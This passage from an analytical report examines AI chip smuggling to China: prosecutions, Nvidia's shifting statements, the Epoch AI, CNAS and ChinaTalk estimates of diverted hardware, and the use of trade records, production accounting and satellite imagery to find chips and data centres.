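Florida prosecutors allege that a fake property company in Tampa sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Police stopped two further shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers with H100s. Tom's Hardware reports that shortly before Sun's plea, authorities in California arrested the chief executive of another technology company over an alleged $300 million of Nvidia servers.

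In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, in a case involving 130 Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chip, according to United Daily News. Tom's Hardware reports nine defendants. The charges are breach of trust and forgery, and the court in Keelung held preparatory hearings in October and November. A project manager at the data centre that rented space to the buyer denies any crime and compares his role to a landlord's.

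The prosecutors claim that the Nvidia manager knew the rented space could not support 130 such servers and concealed this from the company's checkers. BIS treats such a mismatch between chips and power as a warning sign. When the original buyer couldn't pay, a middleman found two customers in mainland China. The last 56 servers were to travel through Japan, but Taiwanese customs asked for an export licence, and a defendant exposed the scheme by applying with false information.

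The Taiwanese order came to 1,040 chips, assuming the usual eight per server. A 100 MW mining farm could buy about that many with a year's income.

The headline value of a case can be several times the value of what arrived.

| Case | Ordered or bought | Said to have reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million |
| Hao Global | $161 million | About $50 million |
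| English, Kelly and Zheng | $170 million, then another 500 servers | None |
| Florida | 400 A100s, 50 H200s, ten H100 supercomputers | 400 A100s |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Up to 74 servers |

Orders in the first three cases totaled $2.8 billion, of which about $560 million, or a fifth, is documented as having arrived. The true share could be much higher, because the Supermicro figure covers only three weeks.

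### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 Dell AI servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. The server model holds eight processors, so the shipments would have carried nearly 9,000, about a ninth as many as Epoch AI attributes to the Supermicro case. The figures come from trade records, and nobody has shown publicly how the servers were used in Russia.

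Russia gets ordinary electronics on a much larger scale. Gerut reports that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 per cent of them to the US. Many are commodity parts such as microcontrollers, which are cheap and sold almost everywhere. They can guide a missile but can't train an AI model. The smugglers who supply them may know routes that would also work for AI servers, but a microcontroller in a Russian drone is not evidence that they have used those routes to move AI servers.

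None of the court cases above involves AI chips for Iran or North Korea. A Brooklyn jury did convict Huawei on 24 November 2026 on charges that included doing business in both countries and lying to banks and officials, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). American prosecutors had first brought charges in early 2019, and Huawei plans to appeal. Huawei is mainly a telecommunications supplier, and AI processors were not central to the trial.

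The lack of a case is weak evidence that Iran and North Korea have no diverted AI chips. David Rybicki, an export enforcement lawyer, told Gerut that the top American priority is "anything with a China nexus". A few hundred chips would make a big difference to a small research programme, and they would fit in a shipment smaller than the one Taiwan's customs officers stopped. Iran and North Korea could also buy from resellers inside China, where American investigators have much less access to records.

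The scale of diversion to China is easier to establish. The Supermicro indictment alone covers hardware worth more than eight times as much as the servers that Bloomberg traced to Russia. Chinese buyers can also get chips legally under licences that BIS has granted since December 2025.

### Nvidia's changing position

For a long time Nvidia flatly denied in public that its chips were being diverted. Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the company's general counsel for the evidence behind that claim. In May 2026, after the Supermicro arrests, a spokesperson told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia doesn't service or support diverted systems. The spokesperson also credited the company's checks with leading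 to prosecutions.

Members of the House questioned Huang about this for almost 12 hours on 1 December. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* describes his answers as mostly "I do not recall" or "I don't know". But in the transcript, released three days later, he admitted under oath that AI processors had been smuggled into China and that by early 2026 he personally knew of evidence of diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Lawyers suing Nvidia seize ‘gold mine’ in Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*.

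He made the admission publicly in the Senate on 3 December, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *‘I need to be more careful’*, 2026). He told one senator that he had first suspected diversion "around 2025" (IBTimes UK, *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*). He still denies that Nvidia broke export law or knowingly diverted anything.

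Huang attributes the leak to "our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This matches the Supermicro indictment quite well, since Nvidia sells to Supermicro, which sells to Company-1, which supplies China. It fits the Taiwanese case less well, because prosecutors there accuse an Nvidia manager of helping the sale go through.

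Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it was still investigating. He has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, so he is not a neutral judge. He also said that inspections had been blocked, which makes the lack of proof weaker evidence that no smuggling occurred. On 4 December Nvidia announced that its board had begun an independent investigation into whether his conduct had led to violations of American law.

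The guilty pleas had already established that smuggling happens, and the admission confirms it. Huang gave no estimate of how many chips have gone to China, and Nvidia may not know. It sells to server makers and distributors, so it depends on them, or on inspections, to learn where a chip ends up.

### Prices, dates and what the files leave out

Court records are most informative about prices. Hsu ordered more than 7,000 chips, a mix of H100s and H200s, for roughly $160 million, or about $23,000 per chip. English's alleged order came to $227,000 per server, or $28,000 per chip. Neither price included a smuggler's premium, because both men were dealing with ordinary suppliers. Hsu's supplier believed the sale was legal, and English's refused it. The premium is added later, when buyers in China pay $42,000 or more per chip.

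The records can also show who financed a purchase. Hsu received more than $50 million by wire transfer from companies and people with links to China, including a logistics firm in Hong Kong, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). That almost equals the $53 million he paid his supplier, so his buyers did not need mined cryptocurrency to pay for the chips.

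In these cases, arrests and charges came long after the orders or shipments. English allegedly placed his first order in October 2023 and the arrests came 29 months later. The Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 led to an indictment after ten months, and a jury will hear the case almost two years after the shipments at the earliest. Rybicki expects that cases now under investigation may not lead to charges for several years. The files available in December 2026 therefore mostly describe the trade of 2023 to 2025, before BIS licensed the H200 for China and tightened the rules for Southeast Asia.

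An increase in cases could reflect more enforcement staff rather than more smuggling. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the 2027 fiscal year, which would double its export-control workforce. Penalty totals can also be a misleading measure of AI chip smuggling. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026, but most of that came from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, and Cadence, which makes chip design software.

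Prosecutors can count only the schemes they have found. Hsu bought in North Carolina, and the Florida defendants shipped from the United States, so American agents could seize goods and demand records. When an Asian distributor sells a server built in Asia to a Chinese company that pays in Hong Kong, the sale leaves far less evidence within reach of an American court. The cases therefore set a minimum for the amount of smuggling, but like Tavanir's seizure counts, they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

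The case files contain the least evidence about what the chips were used for. At the press conference on the Texas case, US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei spoke of weapons design, drones and intelligence analysis, all of which such chips can support. His office did not speculate about what the buyers were doing with Hsu's chips or whether a foreign government was involved. Chinese procurement notices sometimes identify the buyer. Head Topics reports that, according to such notices, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has links to the defence industry, bought two H200s through a Chinese supplier. This does not establish how the chips were used, because a university could use them to model a missile or to teach a class.

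## Estimating diversion from trade records and market data

Court cases establish only a minimum for the amount of smuggling. To estimate the total, researchers also use procurement notices, customs declarations, company registers and sellers' advertisements, and then estimate what is missing from these sources. The most detailed estimate is that hardware equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

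### Procurement contracts

Chinese universities, government offices and military units publish many of their tenders and contracts, and some of these name the chip. C4ADS (2026) searched such records for *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, worth $1.7 million and enough for seven standard AI servers. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. The chips were often a small part of a large mixed order, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

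C4ADS describes four purchases individually, and they differ a lot as evidence:

- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. The supplier belongs to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.
- Peking University's Health Science Centre awarded a contract for an Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. The switch is under export control, but it isn't an AI chip.
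- Minzu University awarded a contract for a facial recognition server. C4ADS doesn't identify the chips in it.
- Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s (a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China) and ten gaming cards. It had not yet awarded the contract.

Only the first is an awarded contract for a named AI chip, and even that doesn't prove smuggling. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until October 2022 and A800s until October 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they bought about 198,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, and a reseller could have got four A100s from that stock. An H100 is better evidence, because Nvidia never had permission to sell it in China. Nvidia also lacked permission to sell the H200 there until the last two days of the period C4ADS studied.

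In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. He found that sellers frequently put American chips inside servers they described as domestic, so a search of the records for "Nvidia" would miss them. Some military buyers also bought computing as a service, which leaves no chip purchase in the buyer's records.

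Searching for suppliers instead of products leads to overcounting. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids from institutions on the US Entity List since 2022, but the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products.

Private companies in China don't have to publish their tenders, and the internet companies among them are probably the country's largest buyers of AI chips. Procurement records are therefore good evidence that particular state institutions want restricted chips, and sometimes that they get them, but they are a poor basis for estimating the national total.

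### Customs records and company registers

A customs declaration usually lists the exporter, the importer, a product code, a short description, the weight and the value. Data companies sell individual declarations for some countries, and researchers search them for chip names. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

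Others have found similar but smaller flows. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigators All Eyes on Wagner, identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS noticed a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and that had also sent out similar hardware.

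The 50 shipments averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight chips. At the manufacturer's price of about $31,000 per chip, they contained about 430 chips. If Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 diverted chips for 2024 and 2025 is roughly right, this method found about one in a thousand.

The main reason is that C4ADS counts only chips that the documents name explicitly. It misses shipments whose declarations don't name a chip such as the A100, and sellers in China have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. The routes may also reflect which data are for sale. If declarations from Vietnam and India are easier to buy than those from Singapore, researchers will find more smuggling through Vietnam and India.

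Company registers list directors, shareholders, addresses and founding dates. Investigators can use them to spot a company that ordered $50 million of servers a month after it was founded, or two supposedly unrelated buyers with the same director. Registers are much less useful when owners use nominees (people who hold shares on someone else's behalf) or holding companies in places that keep ownership secret. C4ADS traced the ownership of Megaspeed and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

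Under the American rules of November 2026, a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever they are sent. A company register could now provide the main evidence of a violation, even if the chips never left Malaysia. However, it would have to show that the parent company has its headquarters in China, since an owner with Chinese ties would not be enough.

### Comparing two countries' trade statistics

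Every legal shipment should appear twice in official statistics, once as an export and once as an import. If smugglers hide a shipment from one customs service but declare it to the other, the two totals will differ. Let $X$ be the exports that one country records to a partner, $M$ the imports that the partner records from it, and $f$ the cost of freight and insurance as a share of the goods' value, which import figures usually include and export figures don't. The unexplained gap is

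$$G = M - (1 + f)\,X$$

In a hypothetical example, Malaysia records $2 billion of server exports to China, while China records $2.3 billion of server imports from Malaysia. If freight and insurance add 5 per cent, China should record $2.1 billion, which leaves $200 million unexplained. If all of it were smuggled AI hardware, it would amount to about 6,500 chips.

Smuggling to China would tend to produce a gap in this direction. The exporter has to deceive Malaysian customs, but buying and selling these chips is legal in China, so the importer has less reason to lie there. If the smuggler describes the servers as toys to both countries' customs services, no gap appears.

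In practice several other things produce gaps of the same size:

- **Product codes.** Countries share product codes only to six digits. Code 8471.50 covers computer processing units of many kinds, so an AI server can fall under it alongside an ordinary web server. Code 8473.30 covers computer parts, from graphics boards to cheap metal brackets.
- **Re-exports.** Importers usually record where goods were made, and exporters record where they are sending them. If a Taiwanese server goes to China by way of Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia while China may record an import from Taiwan. The figures then disagree even if everyone has filled in the forms honestly. Prosecutors describe smugglers using just this kind of route.
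- **Whole servers.** Chips account for most of an AI server's price, but the statistics count one server. An analyst can look for unusually expensive ones, since an eight-chip AI server costs well over $200,000 and an ordinary server perhaps $8,000. But 400 AI servers, with 3,200 chips, would raise the average price of a group of 100,000 ordinary ones by only about 11 per cent, which a change in memory prices could also do.

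Timing, exchange rates and mistakes add more noise. The comparison might reveal a surge as large as the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China in three weeks of 2025, but it won't detect a thousand chips. None of the published estimates of smuggling relies on it.

### Epoch AI's estimate from alleged diversion

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It calculates the total twice, first from chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain and then from sellers inside China. The first calculation works like this:

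1. **List the allegations.** Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed for 111,000, which leaves only a tenth for all the other cases. Epoch AI leaves out attempts that it knows failed.
2. **Discount them.** Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Supermicro's $2.5 billion of servers went there, and anywhere from none to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent.
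3. **Allow for undetected smuggling.** Epoch AI divides what remains by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Its median is 25 per cent.
4. **Repeat with different assumptions.** A computer draws a random value for each uncertain number, calculates the total, and does this many times. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of its results gives the uncertainty.

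The median result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and 90 per cent of the results fall between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

The detection rate has by far the largest effect. If $A$ is the alleged amount, $q$ the share of it that really reached China and $d$ the detection rate, the total is

$$T = \frac{A \times q}{d}$$

The table shows what happens to the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents at different detection rates.

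| Detection rate | Total if all allegations are right | Total if half are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 564,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 235,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 176,000 |

In the last column, the 25 per cent row is close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000, and the top and bottom rows are close to the ends of its interval. So the simulation gives roughly the same results as if half the alleged chips had arrived, and most of its range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

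Epoch AI gives the range of that rate as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The discrepancy affects only the lower limit of the estimate, which in the last column would be 176,000 if the maximum rate is 80 per cent and 235,000 if it is 60 per cent.

Epoch AI based the 25 per cent figure on research into other crimes rather than data on chips. That research found that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is more like these crimes than like drug smuggling, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can discover earlier shipments from the paperwork. The comparison is reasonable for a company like Supermicro's customer, which bought servers for two years, but less convincing for someone who sends 50 chips to Hong Kong once and closes the company. Cases also take years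 to become public, so when Epoch AI made the estimate, the detection rate was probably lower for 2025 than for 2024.

Dividing by the detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the list of allegations. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, each chip on the list adds four to the total. If Megaspeed turned out to have diverted nothing, the 564,000 in the table would fall to 342,000, a drop twice as large as the amount Megaspeed allegedly diverted.

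Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That is slightly more confident than its own combined estimate, in which the total has about a 5% chance of being below 290,000.

### The estimate from sellers in China

The second calculation starts with evidence from China's grey market, where sellers have to advertise to find customers. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One seller described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

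*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, added a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers can advertise the same server, and a broker can advertise one that he doesn't have yet.

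Epoch AI estimates diversion by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, and uses a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer journalists counted them that year. It assumes each seller handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the months in 2025 when the US halted H20 exports. The Financial Times reported that sellers handled over $1 billion of chips during that halt, and that one of them, Gate of the Era, handled about $400 million.

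Some buyers arrange their own smuggling and never deal with these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through the market and scales up its estimate to include the rest.

A rough hand calculation for 2024 starts with the geometric midpoints of that year's ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives 120,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 145,000 for the year. The simulation also has to allow for a few very large sellers. Their sales have no natural upper limit, so its results extend much further above the median than below it. For the two years together, the median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the 90 per cent interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

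Epoch AI also publishes a quarterly curve of smuggling. It spreads the 2024 total across the quarters in line with H100 production three months earlier, so the steady rise in the curve is an assumption and not something reporters observed.

### How independent the two estimates are

Epoch AI combines the calculations by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the one from alleged diversion. The result has a median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to 700,000 than to the more heavily weighted 530,000 because the estimates have long upper tails, and one high draw is enough to pull the average up. For example, if two estimates are each equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million, both have a median of 500,000, but the median of their average is 950,000.

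Averaging also narrows the interval, because a low draw from one estimate often offsets a high draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If the errors always moved together, the interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

The two estimates share some evidence. Five cases, totaling about 9,300 chips, appear in the tables for both. The $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times reported may also overlap with the Supermicro case, because Supermicro servers were popular with the sellers in the newspaper's investigation. Such overlap doesn't cause double counting, because Epoch AI averages the two totals instead of adding them. But if one newspaper source exaggerated, both estimates could be too high.

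However, the most important assumptions are separate. The first calculation depends on a detection rate from tax evasion and fraud, and the second depends on the number of sellers and their sales. Either assumption could be badly wrong without affecting the other calculation. Their rough agreement is therefore some evidence for both estimates, although with intervals this wide, disagreement would have been surprising.

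### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In its model, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers, while real cloud companies acting as fronts buy in bulk and send on part of their stock. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the medians, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

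| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
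| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing capacity. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54 per cent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer generation, each worth about 2.5 H100s. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83 per cent were H100s or H200s, while CNAS put the share at 67 per cent and included more of the weaker A100s.

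Part of the remaining difference comes from mixing units. ChinaTalk got its total of 452,000 by adding its own 312,000 H100-equivalents to CNAS's 140,000 chips, as if each of those chips were an H100. Using the 103,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to CNAS would bring the total to 415,000.

Two of the three estimates draw on the third, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI also took its range for sales per seller and its number of sellers in 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical seller handles, the mistake carried over to the other two.

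The estimates also change a lot when a new case appears. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it. An earlier forecast, in *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), was much further off. It expected that smugglers who aimed for large quantities could move 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 51 times higher and lies outside the interval. Grunewald and Aird did foresee the method, since they thought cloud companies acting as fronts could move far more chips than small shell companies. Grunewald later co-wrote the CNAS estimate.

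All of these totals run to the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips then made up about a third of the computing capacity in China and 3 per cent of the world's. The chips weren't all in one place, and if most buyers got a few hundred each, very few of them could train a large model.

### Counting from the production side

Another approach is to estimate how many chips exist and subtract those with known owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and estimates their output mainly from revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, so Epoch AI splits that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI doesn't track individual chips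 or serial numbers.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how large a secret AI cluster could be. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to everyone else. They expect that researchers could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they take that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

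The 20.2 million figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The 1.12 million figure for China can't be a count of all chips there, because ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts 1.5 million H20s sold to China. But it is close to the roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and Huawei's chips combined.

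The difference matters to anyone looking for physical hardware. A million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 B200s or more than 3 million A100s.

Most of the 4.5 million can be broadly accounted for. For the Chinese part, Epoch AI knows the country but not the companies. The rest belongs to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the US, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own servers, such as Tesla, which has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. This group would also include smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia didn't mistake them for sales to its largest customers. At the median estimate, they would make up about a fifth of the 3.36 million.

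Subtraction cannot reveal those smuggled chips, because the margins of error are too large. Nvidia makes over 60 per cent of the computing capacity in the ledger, or about 12 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI had overestimated the big customers' share of that by 5 percentage points, another 600,000 would belong to "other" owners, nearly as much as the whole smuggling estimate. On 15 April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an even larger error. It had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly, which had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "other" group.

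The limit that Koopmanschap and Barten propose is useful for ruling out very large secret projects. Nobody could have hidden 10 million H100-equivalents from this kind of accounting. It is less reliable near a million, for several reasons:

- **Known owners can hide things.** A company in the traced group could run a secret cluster, or let somebody else use its chips. Epoch AI records who owns computing capacity, not where it is or what it does.
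- **Some chips aren't in the ledger.** ChinaTalk attributes about 200,000 H100-equivalents to Chinese makers other than Huawei, which Epoch AI doesn't track. Nvidia's own unsold stock, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025 including parts and unfinished goods, is also outside the total.
- **Some chips in the ledger aren't running.** Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when the designer books the revenue, and it may then spend months with a server maker or in a warehouse. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, either.

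The remainder is the sum of what thousands of owners hold. An unlisted university with 200 chips adds to it just as a secret laboratory would, so the remainder also isn't evidence that any hidden cluster exists.

This accounting is far too coarse to detect diversion to a country like Iran. A thousand chips would be about one twenty-thousandth of the total, and finding them would require records of individual chips. Grunewald and Aird proposed that BIS keep a registry of who owns controlled chips outside the US, and CNAS later proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Even these records would contain only what owners declared, so someone would still have to check that the chips were there.

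## Finding data centres from satellite images and electricity demand

The cheapest way to check a country's declarations about its chips from abroad is to photograph the buildings that house them. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and in a large enough data centre the cooling equipment is visible from space. Electricity records can show how much power the building uses, if whoever holds them will share them. Both methods can find data centres, but neither can identify diverted chips inside one, and those chips may well be in a data centre that is already known.

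### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's database of AI data centres relies on a method that Epoch AI documents in detail. It has four steps:

1. Find a candidate site. Most leads come from news reports, company announcements and other people's databases. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, the researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already seen similar ones at an Amazon site in Indiana.
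2. Identify and count the equipment. A data centre has cooling units on or beside the building, rows of diesel backup generators, and a substation. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.
3. Convert cooling into power. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans.
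4. Convert power into computing, using the power and speed of the chips that the building probably holds.

The third step uses the formula

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of cooling units} \times \text{capacity per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the site states the towers' water flow, which converts to 212 MW by the industry's usual factors, within 1% of the model's estimate. Some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so the formula divides by an overhead factor. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power, so the computers in this building can draw between 175 and 210 MW.

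The fourth step is

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{server and other IT overhead}}$$

Epoch AI sets the combined overhead at 1.74 for chips from makers other than Nvidia. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, and a building with 100 MW can hold about 57,000 of them. Often the company hasn't announced which chips it uses. In that case Epoch AI assumes the building holds the chips its owner was acquiring one quarter before the building opened.

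Converting a site's power into computing capacity requires an assumption about which chips it holds, which is a weak point for anyone looking for diverted hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to a campus in Inner Mongolia, where three working buildings have an estimated 170 MW of IT power. Assuming the chips are Huawei's own Ascend processors, that power would run 81,000 H100-equivalents, at 2.1 kilowatts each. Colossus 2 in Memphis uses 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. With chips that efficient, the Horinger buildings would hold 200,000 H100-equivalents, and their roofs could look the same. There is no sign that Huawei has done this, but the database would list an operator with smuggled Nvidia servers as using whatever chips it was known to buy legally.

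Sometimes the owner of the chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW of IT power, and says only that the chips there possibly belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

### Error and coverage

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This comparison slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference figures. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

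Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error than getting its fan speed wrong. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size, but a mistake that turned 60 MW into 90 MW would be much harder to notice.

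Some buildings don't fit the model. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans on the outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

Documents, where they exist, help a lot in estimating a data centre's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147. American developers have to file air-quality permits for their generators, and many local governments post these online. An analyst studying a site in Iran would usually have only the images, so the estimated range would be much wider.

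Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of capacity (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The estimate for 3 December was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

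This 46 per cent isn't a detection rate, because Epoch AI deliberately starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity is therefore at sites it hasn't tried to find. The 96 sites it listed in late November average 157 MW of IT power, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing. On the other hand, Epoch AI learned of most of the 96 because somebody had announced them, reported on them or applied for a permit. The database therefore can't show how well the method would work on a site without any such lead.

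### Checking what companies claim

Satellite images have been most useful for checking claims about sites whose location is already known. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examines two such sites. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so it isn't an independent test of that method.

Khazna, an Emirati company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, which would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A satellite image from the day before shows a marked perimeter and disturbed ground, so work had begun. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. By then the company had also postponed the completion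 of the first phase to December 2026. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges.

The other site is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. The photographs were taken from an aeroplane flown over the site for this purpose, though a good satellite image would have worked as well. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Anyone could count the turbines and compare the number with a legal limit, but an export-control investigator has a harder job because the chips are indoors.

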